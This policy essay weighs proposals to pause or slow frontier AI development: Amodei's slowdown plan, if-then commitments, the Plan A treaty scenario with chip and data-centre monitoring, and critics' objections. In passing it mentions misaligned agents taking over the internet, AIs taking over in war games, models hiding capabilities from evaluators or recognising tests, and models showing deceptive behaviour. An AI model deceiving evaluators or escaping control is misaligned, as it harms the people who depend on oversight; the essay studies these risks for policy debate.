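Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wants to slow down for the "most treacherous stretch of the journey". He opposes a stop or pause because authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The Indian Express reports that he also considers a full global pause unlikely because compliance would be extremely difficult to verify.

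Zvi objects that one of these reasons, fear of authoritarian states, counts against a pause by one country or company but not against a pause that includes everyone. He wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if all the relevant parties joined. If Amodei would still refuse, his argument has to rest on the benefits of AI and his confidence in safety, not fear of China. Zvi sees no explanation of why Amodei is confident, or of how Anthropic would find out that he was wrong.

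### Missing the moment

A developer that saves its delay may fail to use it in time. Suppose it is nine months ahead, and its estimate of when models will become dangerous could be wrong by six months in either direction. If it waits until the estimated date, it may be six months too late. To be safe, it has to stop six months before that date. But if the danger is six months further off than estimated, it will spend its whole nine-month lead studying models that are a year of development short of the dangerous ones, and have no lead left for that last year. Being conservative, as supporters of the surgical pause advise, protects against disaster but gives up much of the benefit of waiting.

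People who have seen the evidence can still disagree about whether a company has passed a threshold, as Cotra and METR's review did over Anthropic. Certification at set capabilities would reduce the guesswork by tying the slowdown to things evaluators can test, though it depends on models not hiding what they can do. The waiting period avoids this problem but requires a definition of what it covers. Belrose warned in 2023 that laboratories would exploit loopholes in the term "frontier model", and a company could also describe a new model as a minor update, or its capabilities work as safety work.

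### Too little time to legislate

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei likens political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. That slowness is a serious problem for his plan, given his own dates. In September 2026 he feared that a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months, or between March and September 2027. By the end of November he had published what he called an early outline of possible legislation, and Congress would still have had to write a bill, pass it and set up an agency to enforce it.

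He replies that companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime, with evaluators on site to check compliance. But some of the most useful agreements would need the competition exemption first, so the government could delay the voluntary route too. A better reply is to pass the law before anyone needs it. A waiting period would slow companies relatively little at today's pace, so they may object less now than they would once it took away most of their speed. The same applies to other laws that officials could prepare before a warning shot. Supporters of this approach would still have to win an early vote on weak evidence, though for a smaller sacrifice than a pause.

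His plan for China would take even longer. According to The Indian Express, he argues that if the United States widened its lead over the next three to five years, both sides would have more room to negotiate limits, but the danger he describes would arrive years before then. A wider lead could still help by giving American developers longer to slow down before China caught up. But export controls would have to widen the lead faster than the slowdown reduced it, and The New Indian Express criticizes the September essay for not resolving this tension.

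### Rivals at the moment of greatest temptation

The most dangerous stretch is also when a rival gains most by continuing. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* observes that scientific rivals sometimes restrain themselves but commercial ones rarely do, and cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models in about a month in autumn 2026, while Anthropic held back new releases. This shows how little one company's restraint slows the field, though not that Google broke any promise.

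The New Indian Express applies a two-player race model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of its four outcomes, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to take advantage. Amodei would deal with this by keeping advanced chips from China. But in the model, the laggard stops sprinting when it raises its estimate of how much a catastrophe would harm it, and cutting its chip supply does not change that estimate. The newspaper notes that Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. Chip controls could still leave the laggard unable to catch up in time, but they would not give it a reason to agree to a speed limit.

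A speed limit is also hard to check. Amodei's precedent is the SALT agreements of the Cold War, which capped missiles that satellites could count. From outside, a data centre training a successor model looks the same as one answering users' questions. Embedded evaluators could tell the difference inside American companies, but nobody has proposed an arrangement Beijing would accept for placing them inside Chinese ones.

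The prospects for coordination are better among American companies. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) doubts that coordination is as hard as people assume, since four of the people who seem unable to resist the race themselves say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk. Five months later, three rival companies backed Amodei's call, and OpenAI matched his promise on evaluators. But endorsements are easy to make, and Amodei seems to agree. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, he wrote that regulating all American frontier companies is the most effective way to pace AI development because it reaches those unwilling to cooperate.

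### Who gains from the rules

Critics on the American right think Amodei wants regulation because it would protect Anthropic, which went public in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The American Conservative calls the plan a cartel and says that burdensome rules would strangle young companies. It also questions whether the evaluators are independent. The magazine says that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, and that Holden Karnofsky, who helped found that funder, has since joined Anthropic, where his wife (Amodei's sister) is president. It adds that Anthropic is paying Accenture, another evaluator, $1 billion over five years. The economist George Stigler argued more generally half a century ago that industries, as a rule, acquire the regulation that governs them.

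Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) takes the cartel charge seriously but separates what Anthropic promised from what it asked of others. It argues that the promise to let evaluators in is credible because keeping it is expensive and exposes confidential information. The common limits and the deal with Beijing that Anthropic asked for deserve more suspicion because they would bind competitors too. The article also doubts that the world needs an agreement on the speed of AI to keep agents inside a badly configured test environment, since strict containment and full civil liability might be enough.

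Amodei answers part of this objection. He opposes any federal law that would stop states from going further, and he says that obeying AI legislation should not shield a company from liability. He also says nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. A company that only wanted protection would probably have asked for the opposite on all three. Zvi agrees with him on state laws and liability, but doubts that risk reports would restrain a company trying to game them. He also thinks the laboratories have not given evaluators the full access they promised.

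How much the leaders would gain depends on the rule. Paperwork burdens a large company less than a small one, although rules confined to frontier models would not apply to a start-up until it was spending enormous sums itself. A waiting period could work against the leader. Anthropic's version applies only to models that advance the frontier, so if Congress copied that definition, a company slightly behind could deploy its newest model immediately while the leader waited. A limit on the pace of everyone's progress would favour Anthropic more, because it would tend to keep companies in their current order, with Anthropic near the top.

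## The case for agreeing early and stopping when a trigger is reached

Like Amodei's waiting period, an if-then commitment postpones most of its burden until AI is more dangerous. The parties agree in advance to take a stated measure, which may include stopping, if an AI system reaches a stated capability. They commit while the burden is distant and nobody knows who will be in the lead when it arrives, and they bear it only if there is evidence of danger.

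Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments in 2023, explains them in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Their main political advantage is that people can sign without agreeing on how near the danger is. Someone who expects dangerous models next year will expect strong safeguards next year, while someone who thinks such models are fifty years away will expect to pay for some tests and little else. Karnofsky wrote in 2023 that the world would pause immediately if it were up to him, but he promoted conditional commitments because he thought far more people would support them. He now helps design Anthropic's policy of this kind, according to Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*, so he has a stake in how people judge such policies.

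### The parts of an if-then commitment

A complete commitment needs a trigger, a test, a required measure, a judge and a penalty. Karnofsky's worked example concerns AI that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons.

The trigger is a model whose step-by-step guidance could give a malicious person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky imagines someone with a college education but no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend.

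Nobody can run the ideal test, which would give such people the model and some basic equipment, tell them to make the weapon, and compare them with a group that had only textbooks and search engines. Testers could substitute a harmless organism that poses similar difficulties, but this is slow and expensive, so most of them just ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. A model that answers badly would probably make a poor adviser, but these easier tests can't establish whether one that answers well would make a good one.

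For that stage, Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice. For example, the model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still be harmless in the real world, but no better test would remain, so Karnofsky thinks the developer should assume a strong possibility that the danger is real. He also suggests leaving a margin by acting when tests show that a model is getting close, because better prompting or extra tools can bring out abilities that the testers missed.

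The measure requires the company to offer the model only in ways that stop a determined user from extracting the advice, and to guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so well that terrorists are very unlikely to steal them. A company that can't do both must not release or even keep the model. Karnofsky says that in practice it would probably have to pause development once the warning signs appeared.

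At first the company mostly judges itself, with some oversight from its board and outside auditors. An outside team could also attack the safeguards and approve them only if its attacks failed. Karnofsky's example includes no penalty, but he expects regulators to take over enforcement eventually, and they could fine the company or order it to withdraw the model. Until then, a company that ignores its promise risks little beyond its reputation.

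To choose triggers, Karnofsky looks for capabilities that might arrive fairly soon and that carry either some real likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. The safeguards should also be difficult or expensive, since a company can adopt easy, cheap ones now. Of his six candidates, two concern chemical and biological weapons, two hacking and one mass persuasion. The sixth, the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, matters most for a pause. Cotra thought Anthropic had already passed this kind of threshold, on evidence that outsiders mostly could not see.

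### Why the leader would want to break its promise

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if the people who made it in good faith will later prefer to abandon it, even though nothing unexpected has happened. If-then commitments have this problem because the trigger is reached when the leader has the most to lose by stopping.

Suppose three evenly matched companies consider promising to pause once AI can automate its own research. (All the figures are invented.) They think there is a 30% chance that AI will reach that point within three years. If it does, a pause would cost $50 billion for whichever company is ahead at the time and $5 billion for each of the other two. The reduced risk of catastrophe would be worth $30 billion to each company, but only if all three pause.

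None of the three companies knows who will be ahead, so each expects to lose $20 billion on average if the trigger is reached. Because the chance of that is 30%, the promise to pause has an expected cost of $6 billion and an expected benefit of $9 billion for each company, and all three sign. When the trigger is reached, the two followers still want the pause, which is worth a net $25 billion to each. The leader has learned nothing new about the danger, but it now knows that it is ahead. It would lose $50 billion and gain $30 billion by pausing, so it is $20 billion better off breaking its promise.

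A penalty of more than $20 billion would make the leader comply. If the leader has only an even chance of being caught and punished, the penalty has to exceed $40 billion. If the companies had underestimated the prize and the leader stood to lose $500 billion by stopping, the penalty would have to exceed $470 billion even if punishment were certain, and few courts could collect that much.

The leader could avoid openly breaking its promise by saying that the test was flawed, that its safeguards were adequate, or that the threshold had been naive. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes promises people might have made in 2020, such as halting AI development if a model showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. Models have since shown such behaviour or come close, and the companies have continued development.

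Nobody made that promise, and it might have been a bad one, since a model that deceives a tester in a laboratory may be no threat to anyone outside. But a company could make the same objection to any trigger written today. Karnofsky himself warns that many current tests and safeguards could look ill-conceived after another year or two. A sensible commitment therefore has to allow for revision, which also gives the leader a respectable excuse not to stop.

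### What could hold the parties to it

A law would take the decision away from the company whose interests had changed, and it would bind that company's domestic rivals too. In September 2024, Karnofsky sketched a path in which companies would experiment with voluntary promises for a year or two, then accept formal standards and audits, and policymakers could write regulations perhaps about two years after the start. That would make late 2026 about the earliest date. The legislature would still have to act before the trigger was reached, and a later legislature could repeal the law. In 2023, Karnofsky thought a moratorium enacted by Congress with broad public support would probably help, even if enforcement was weak at first. He thought a pause would be harmful if it relied on executive orders that the next president would probably reverse, was patchily enforced, and had no effect on chips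 or algorithms.

Outside judges need access to unreleased models, enough skill to understand what they see, and an income that doesn't depend on pleasing the company. They also need a rule for doubtful cases. Karnofsky concedes that testers will probably never be able to rule out a dangerous capability completely. A commitment to stop may therefore take effect immediately if it requires proof of safety, or never if it requires proof of danger.

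Verification has to be in place before the trigger is reached, because engineers need time to design and install the equipment, and the temptation to cheat may grow within months. If inspectors raised the chance of catching a cheat from 50% to 90%, the penalty needed to deter cheating among the three companies would fall from $40 billion to about $22 billion.

Reciprocity means that each party keeps its promise only while the others keep theirs. Karnofsky suggests that early voluntary commitments could include an "escape clause", which lets a company stop complying if a rival outside the agreement is close to building more capable models. This reassures a cautious company that it won't be left behind, but the leading laboratories are usually only a few months apart, so one holdout could release every company from its commitment. Reciprocity is more useful as a threat against the leader. The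 leader would keep its promise without any fine if the followers could resume so quickly that breaking the pause was worth less than $30 billion to it. This requires the followers to notice the breach at once and still be close enough to catch up.

### AI 2040: Plan A

*AI 2040*, a scenario released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, is the fullest attempt to combine these remedies in an agreement between states. The nonprofit research group was already known for *AI 2027*, a scenario that ended in disaster and that Vice President JD Vance read. The group presents the new scenario as "a recommendation, not a prediction". Its six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

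In their story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow down. In the early 2030s, companies keep training stronger models under a capability limit that the two governments raise together. Around 2035, when AI matches the best human experts, the governments hold it there. For about five years, enormous numbers of these systems work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue what people intend. The governments allow development to continue towards superintelligence in 2040 if the problem has been solved, and can extend the pause indefinitely if it hasn't.

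Kokotajlo explained the reasoning in an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Besides slowing research, companies would publish how they train their models, which would help firms in other countries catch up. Each country would regulate its own companies, and everyone could see what the others were doing.

| Part | Karnofsky's weapons example | Plan A |
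|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model that could guide a novice to a mass-casualty weapon | AI about as capable as the best human experts |
| Test | Trials with novices, or easier substitutes | Public research logs and constant monitoring of data centres |
| Required measure | Strong safeguards, or no release and a halt to development | Both countries hold AI at that level |
| Judge | The company, its board and outside auditors | Each country's regulator, with rivals and the public watching |
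| Penalty | None | Diplomatic and trade pressure, then destruction of the newer data centres |

The authors expect the economy to keep growing during the pause. They depict growth of about 85% a year by 2032–33, and only 8% of Americans in paid work by 2036–37, with a state dividend to support everyone else. If they are right about what expert-level AI can do, politicians could offer voters great wealth along with the pause. Otherwise, the pause would be harder to sell, though probably also less urgent.

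### What has to exist before the pause

*Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post about a plan he partly wrote, describes the preparations. The two governments would begin with new chips. Only a few firms, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories make them, so inspectors could confirm that every new chip went to a licensed customer. Officials would then use sales records to trace the chips already in use, and the plan's authors estimate that they could find 98.5% of them. The chips would go into data centres that both sides could audit. The authors calculate that a secret project using the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

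The monitoring equipment would take another one to two years to develop. Alexander recently recommended grants to organisations working on it, so he has some stake in the idea. According to 80,000 Hours, the first devices would cost less than $10 billion in total and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre.

Kokotajlo distrusts ordinary auditors. An auditor who visits monthly leaves the company unchecked between visits, and one who isn't an expert might mistake dangerous training for harmless safety research. He would rather have companies post research logs on a public website as the work happens, because their rivals would have a strong incentive to complain about violations. Conversations with customers would stay private. His co-authors liked the idea but thought more conventional auditing would probably be enough.

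Both sides also need a way to undo the build-up of chips. If two countries were a year away from superintelligence in 2029 and kept building data centres until the deal collapsed in 2033, they might then be only a month away. The proposal would therefore let each country destroy the other's new data centres. American chips could need a regular code from China to keep running, and Chinese chips a code from the United States. As a cruder safeguard, the United States could put its new centres in Mongolia and China could put its own in Canada, where the other side could seize them with less risk of a world war. Kokotajlo isn't attached to Mongolia and Canada in particular, and admits that Americans may refuse to build abroad at all.

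There is very little time for these preparations. Kokotajlo thinks there is an even chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, so by his own estimate the 2029 deal is as likely as not to come too late. Engineers would need to start on the equipment by 2027 to have it ready even for that deal.

The authors also have reasons not to wait much longer than 2040. Alexander points out that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026 after Russia suspended it, and that the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. Better chips and algorithms would also weaken the inspections over time, as they would under MIRI's draft treaty.

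### Why the two governments might sign

Kokotajlo offers American officials three reasons for a deal and hopes that each official will accept at least one. AI might escape human control. A president or a chief executive who commanded superintelligent systems might end American democracy. Other countries might go to war if they saw that they were about to be overpowered.

He thinks Beijing would refuse today, because its leaders probably don't take loss of control seriously and believe waiting favours them. They could change their minds after more incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, or once they realise America's advantage in chips will keep them behind. A country that expects to lose the race has good reason to accept an enforced tie. China would also be able to read American research, while the United States would secure its lead in computing power.

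Kokotajlo guesses the United States would be harder to persuade, because it is ahead and more likely to think it should keep going. This is the same problem as with the three companies, except that the leader is a government.

His evidence that governments can change course quickly comes partly from about 100 war games his group has run. Players representing the United States and China have often agreed on a drastic shutdown, though not in most games, and usually after an AI had gone rogue. Around ten other games began with an informal agreement to attempt something like Plan A, and those went better on average. But in about two of them, the players limited computing power without opening up the research and made little progress on alignment. A new administration then lifted the limits, and the AIs took over. The games are weak evidence about real governments, since people who volunteer to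 play may worry about AI more than a cabinet would, but they do show that a pause can fail if the time it gains is wasted.

### Objections to Plan A

The authors put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at only 5–20%. Even if it happened, Kokotajlo would expect about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. People who doubt that the plan is politically achievable therefore have little to disagree with, but there are also objections to the plan's design.

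Tom Davidson doubts that the threat of destroying a cheater's data centres would deter anyone. A country under nuclear attack has little left to lose by firing back, but a country that catches a rival cheating on AI can protect its own economy by doing nothing. If it destroys the rival's data centres, it has to expect to lose its own. The damage from punishing a cheater also grows every year as both economies come to depend more on AI, so the rival may bet that it will get away with cheating.

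Kokotajlo wants destroying data centres to be costly, so that nobody does it over a tariff dispute. For lesser breaches he would rely on diplomacy and trade. He accepts that a country might go ahead with something moderately risky because the others were too afraid for their economies to stop it. He thinks the world would still be better off for the earlier years of slower progress. But the extra chips would still be there, so development could then go much faster than if nobody had signed.

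Davidson would therefore stop data centre construction and let algorithms improve. If that deal collapsed, companies would need years to build the missing capacity. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative but prefers his own version, because nobody can uninvent an algorithm and because he suspects that new kinds of AI are more likely to defeat existing safety methods than larger quantities of the same kind. Plentiful chips would also let companies use a safer design that needed ten times the computing power.

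Critics on the forum LessWrong raise a different problem with openness. Published research might lead someone to a method so efficient that a dangerous model could run on modest hardware, outside any monitored data centre. Plan A includes measures to slow work on algorithms but relies on publishing what researchers find, whereas MIRI's draft restricts the research itself. Publication makes cheating by a large company easier to spot, but it also helps anyone cheating in secret.

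Kokotajlo thinks loss of control is more likely than not if the AI race goes on as it is, and a much lower estimate could still justify a slowdown. Semafor reports that accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, dismiss the idea that superintelligent AI will inevitably destroy humanity, but Kokotajlo doesn't claim that this is inevitable.

Richard Ngo argued that domestic concerns might drive AI policy in the United States and China more than their rivalry does. Kokotajlo is sympathetic to this, and after feedback from various people he now wishes the scenario had begun with the United States regulating its own companies and then inviting China to do the same. He thinks Beijing would take the proposal more seriously from a government that had already made some sacrifices. He tentatively suggests that companies spend no more than 20% of their computing power on research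 and training, compared with perhaps half today. He guesses this limit would slow progress by 25–50% and says officials could check compliance without much expertise. The limit also wouldn't have to wait for a treaty, which he considers unlikely.

### The companies' conditional offers

In June 2026, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same, which is a smaller promise of the same general kind. OpenAI's statement supporting international coordination was less specific.

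Anthropic's offer is incomplete as an if-then commitment. It depends on what rivals do rather than on what AI can do, and it doesn't specify who would judge whether the condition had been met or what the penalty would be for not complying. The wording "We expect that we would" also only predicts the company's behaviour, so the company remains free to decide otherwise.

Suppose two companies each promise to stop if the other verifiably stops. If inspection works, they can halt on the same day and confirm that both have done so. Without working inspection, neither company's condition can be met, so both can keep racing without breaking their word. A company that never intends to stop can therefore make the same offer as one that would honour it, and nobody can tell which is sincere.

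The condition is also harder to meet with more companies. If a developer has four rivals and an 80% chance of confirming that any given one has stopped, the chance of confirming all four is 41%, assuming the cases are independent. At 95% each, it rises to 81%.

Verification must also let an honest party prove that it has stopped, as well as catch cheats. Kokotajlo points out that smuggling could prevent this even if China wanted a deal, because the Chinese government might not know where all its chips were and so could not account for them to the United States. He favors either enforcing American export controls properly or repealing them.

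Anthropic says it will do research and help build the systems that a credible pause would need. If those systems existed, a company that had offered to pause could no longer cite the lack of verification as a reason to continue. It could still cite a rival that refused to stop, because Anthropic's condition covers every developer near the frontier, in any country.

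## The case that no pause is achievable or worth having

Some people reject both early and late pauses, and expect little from conditional promises to pause. They usually combine three claims: rivals would not stop, a pause would do harm, and the danger is too speculative to justify one. Each claim can be true without the others. A defence official who takes the danger seriously may still expect China to cheat, and a libertarian who thinks governments could enforce a worldwide pause may fear those governments more than the AI.

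Nora Belrose, a participant in the 2023 debate, argued against any pause in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). She calls her opposition "disjunctive" because she has two separate objections. She thinks nobody is likely to establish a working global pause, and that if somebody did, the institutions enforcing it would make permanent global tyranny unacceptably likely. She would therefore still oppose a pause that was proven to be enforceable.

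### Rivals would not stop

Every country could gain wealth and military power by refusing to join a pause, or by joining and continuing development in secret. Advocates answer that stopping is in each country's own interest, but that is true only if AI is as hard to control as they believe. Belrose doubts that they could persuade every government that it is, especially within three to ten years. She also rejects the ban on chemical weapons as a precedent, because she expects AI to be far more useful than those weapons were. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* asks whether Washington would accept a freeze without being able to confirm Beijing's compliance, and whether Beijing would stop while American companies were ahead.

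If only some Western countries paused, Belrose expects the researchers who care least about safety to join laboratories abroad, perhaps by working remotely. Illegal laboratories in the pausing countries could rent computing power overseas, and other governments would compete to attract the industry. Astral Codex Ten noted in the same year that the companies that care most about safety would also be the most likely to obey. Such a pause could leave the world with nearly as much AI, built by less careful people.

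Anton Leicht, who works on international AI policy, made a similar case in *Press Play To Continue* in 2026, after Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt data centre construction. He argues that Congress could pass a domestic moratorium much sooner than diplomats could negotiate a treaty, and that politicians facing an election would take the quick win. Most of the groups whose votes the bill needs worry about jobs, the environment or concentrated wealth, and they have bigger lobbies than people who fear a catastrophe. The final law might therefore leave out export controls, or let companies keep developing models internally. Money, chips and talent would move abroad, and even one country that stayed out of the treaty could become the industry's new home.

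Supporters of a pause reply that a domestic halt is a stop-gap while governments negotiate. When a critic put this to Belrose, she answered that calling a pause a stop-gap does not make a treaty follow, and asked whether the pause would be worse than no pause if the treaty never came, which nobody can rule out. A better reply draws on Leicht's own point that advanced AI depends on huge data centres and that democracies control most of the supply chain. A country that stayed out would struggle to replace those suppliers quickly. Leicht points out that supply chains migrate and that chips already abroad could be pooled, but both would take time, so his objection is weaker against a short pause than a long one.

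Supporters also expect a warning shot to produce better proposals than today's. Leicht doubts this, because a radical demand usually helps a milder version of the same idea, and he saw none. Democratic moderates such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman rejected the Sanders bill outright. A moderate who borrowed from it would probably keep the popular argument about jobs and drop the one about catastrophe. The laboratory employees' letter and Amodei's proposals are arguably the milder version Leicht found missing, although they came from the industry, not Congress.

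The claim that rivals would not stop would be much weaker if a trial at a rival's data centre showed that inspectors can reliably tell training from ordinary use. Evidence that a rival had slowed down when it was free to continue would also count against the claim. Some strategists would rely on deterrence instead, which needs less trust than an agreement.

### A pause would do harm

One harm Belrose describes is compute overhang, the sudden jump in capability after a pause ends. Most proposals in 2023 would have stopped training but not chip research, because chips have many other uses. Between 2006 and 2021, computing power per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. If that continued, it would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause and 256-fold during a twenty-year one, but only about 15% in six months and 74% in two years. The objection is therefore much more serious for a halt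 that lasts decades.

MIRI's draft treaty would last that long, but its inspectors would control who could use large clusters, which would prevent a sudden jump as long as the inspections held. Belrose doubts that governments would lift a pause so carefully. She expects the decision to become a culture-war issue, almost unrelated to the state of safety research, while countries outside the pause catch up and create pressure to end it quickly. She also worries that a pause might never end, and cites an essay by Matthew Barnett on that possibility. A government that began a pause would have to accept some risk of either outcome.

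Enforcement could also give the state too much power. Dean Ball, the main staff writer on the White House's AI Action Plan, told 80,000 Hours that he fears society will lock itself into "some suboptimal dynamic" and bring about the world it wanted to avoid. Leicht thinks the present arrangement is unusually favourable because several private companies compete at the frontier, democracies have leverage over the supply chain, and a shortage of hardware limits how fast models improve. If a pause broke up this industry, he doubts its replacement would have the same advantages.

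Supporters of a pause can reply, as Kokotajlo does, that power may become concentrated without one too. How much power inspectors need also depends on when they start. Belrose expects enforcement to become harder as training hardware gets cheaper and smaller, since inspectors would have to search more places. Someone who shares her fear of surveillance but thinks a pause may be necessary therefore has a reason to want it early and short.

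A pause would also delay the benefits better AI could bring, including new medicines and possibly defences against other dangers. Semafor argues that today's models could produce years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped now, because companies haven't yet built all the data centres needed to benefit from them. This makes a halt to training seem less harmful, but it counts against the Sanders bill, which would stop the construction of those data centres.

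The claim of harm would be weaker if a real pause ended on its stated date, after researchers had completed useful safety work and the inspectors had given up their extra powers. If any of these things did not happen, the claim would be stronger.

### The danger is too speculative

Belrose puts the burden of proof on people who want a pause, because societies don't pause most new technologies. She also doubts the danger on technical grounds. Researchers can read and change every connection in an artificial neural network, which nobody can do with a brain. The usual training method, gradient descent, adjusts those connections in small steps to improve the model's performance. Belrose argues that this would almost surely weaken any secret plan to kill people, because such a plan doesn't help a model score well.

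A commenter on her essay replied that planning and acquiring knowledge do help models score well, and that a model very good at long-term planning might arrive at a harmful plan as a means to something else. The commenter also thought that researchers could not reliably tell a model that behaves well everywhere from one that has only learned to behave well in training. Models' growing ability to recognise tests and the attack on Hugging Face give this reply some support, because both make good behaviour in training less reassuring, though neither shows that a model secretly plans to harm people.

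Gyges argues in *Against Doom & Pause AI* that AI is roughly a normal science, dangerous in the way physics and biology are, though perhaps more so, and that its risks should be managed in similar ways. Gyges is responding to people who say that AI will almost certainly kill everyone and that only a long or permanent ban makes sense. Many supporters of a pause claim much less, and Scher and colleagues think a 10% chance of extinction would be enough to justify one. Biologists have also halted some of their own experiments, so treating AI like biology does not rule out a pause.

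Ball's version is harder to answer because he accepts much of the danger. He thinks some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive in under 20 years and calls AI-assisted bioweapons research a real threat. But he told Wiblin that a democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive", because the people are supposed to have an impulse first and the government is supposed to respond to it. That works if the first serious harm is survivable and leaves time to respond, which people who fear a catastrophe doubt.

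How much evidence a government needs also depends on the benefits it would lose by pausing. Suppose, using invented figures, that it cares equally about each of the next 50 years, that AI would bring steady benefits throughout, and that a catastrophe would destroy all of them. A one-year pause loses a fiftieth of the benefits, so it is worth having if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than two percentage points. If the pause has only a one-in-four chance of holding, and the country loses the year's benefits either way, it has to lower the risk by more than eight points if it holds. A government that looks only ten years ahead would need a reduction of more than ten points, even from a pause that was certain to hold.

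The calculation leaves out the harm of letting a hostile rival get ahead, which would raise all these thresholds. It also leaves out that a catastrophe could destroy everything people already have, which would lower the thresholds.

The evidence of danger would be stronger if a model passed the hardest practical weapons tests Karnofsky describes, or escaped its developer's control and did serious damage. Several years of much more capable models without such an event would support the sceptics.

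### Early pauses, late pauses or both

| Objection | Against an early pause | Against a late pause |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals would not stop | Strong, because inspectors lack tools and trust | Strong, because cheating pays most |
| Progress would jump when the pause ended | Strong if the pause lasts many years | Weaker if the pause is short |
| The state would gain too much power | Moderate while a few large sites matter most | Strong once small sites matter too |
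| People would lose the benefits of AI | Each month costs less, but the pause may need more months | Each month costs more |
| The danger is too speculative | Strong | Weak once tests or incidents reveal the danger |

People who object only that the danger is too speculative have little reason to refuse an if-then commitment, which would require almost nothing if the danger never appeared. But evidence of danger does not reduce the fear of state power, and could even give a government an excuse for stricter controls.

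The objections that a pause would fail to stop rivals and that it would produce a global tyranny can also undercut each other, because a pause strong enough to threaten tyranny would probably stop most rivals. Belrose avoids contradicting herself by treating these as alternatives, but her argument then depends on there being no pause that is both strict enough to work and limited enough to be safe. The proposals for inspecting only large data centres are attempts to design one.

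### The US administration's position

Donald Trump has made all three claims. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, he told reporters that critics were raising things that "won't happen" and that the United States was ahead of China. He wanted to stay ahead because "whoever wins AI, wins", according to KIOS's *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (2026). AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* reports that he also thought winning would itself help address the risks. On 26 September, after Trump hosted Xi Jinping in Washington, the two governments said they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

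Two days later Trump told Time magazine that regulation could put American companies out of business, and that his guardrail was the Department of Justice. He would send prosecutors and the FBI after companies that did "bad things", according to Anews' *Trump cites Justice Department, FBI as guardrails against artificial intelligence risks* (2026). Relying on prosecutors is an extreme form of reactive government, since they usually act after harm has occurred.

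The administration does not object to companies slowing down on their own. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman to "go ahead" and to stop pretending that they needed anyone's permission. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson likewise said companies could slow down if they wanted, but that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China. Sacks is right that a company acting alone needs no permission, but companies may need it for the joint slowdown Amodei wants exempted from competition law.

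On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. Vice President Vance spoke that day of preferring to work with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* describes four layers of checks that each company promised to set up:

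1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and ensure that models don't hack other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

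Trump called the accord "morally binding", but IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* notes that it creates no enforceable federal requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. The signatories wrote that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time. Even without a law, the accord could have some legal effect, because voluntary commitments can shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including one that never signed, as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name* (2026) explains. A plaintiff might cite the accord against a company that ignored its own auditor.

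The accord partly resembles the plan Leicht prefers to a pause. He would begin with transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers, then build a closely supervised market for independent auditors, and finally pass narrow laws to fix the problems the auditors found. The accord also uses independent auditors, but without the close supervision.

Washington has also weakened a milder measure that could have delayed releases. In a June 2026 executive order, President Trump asked for about a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

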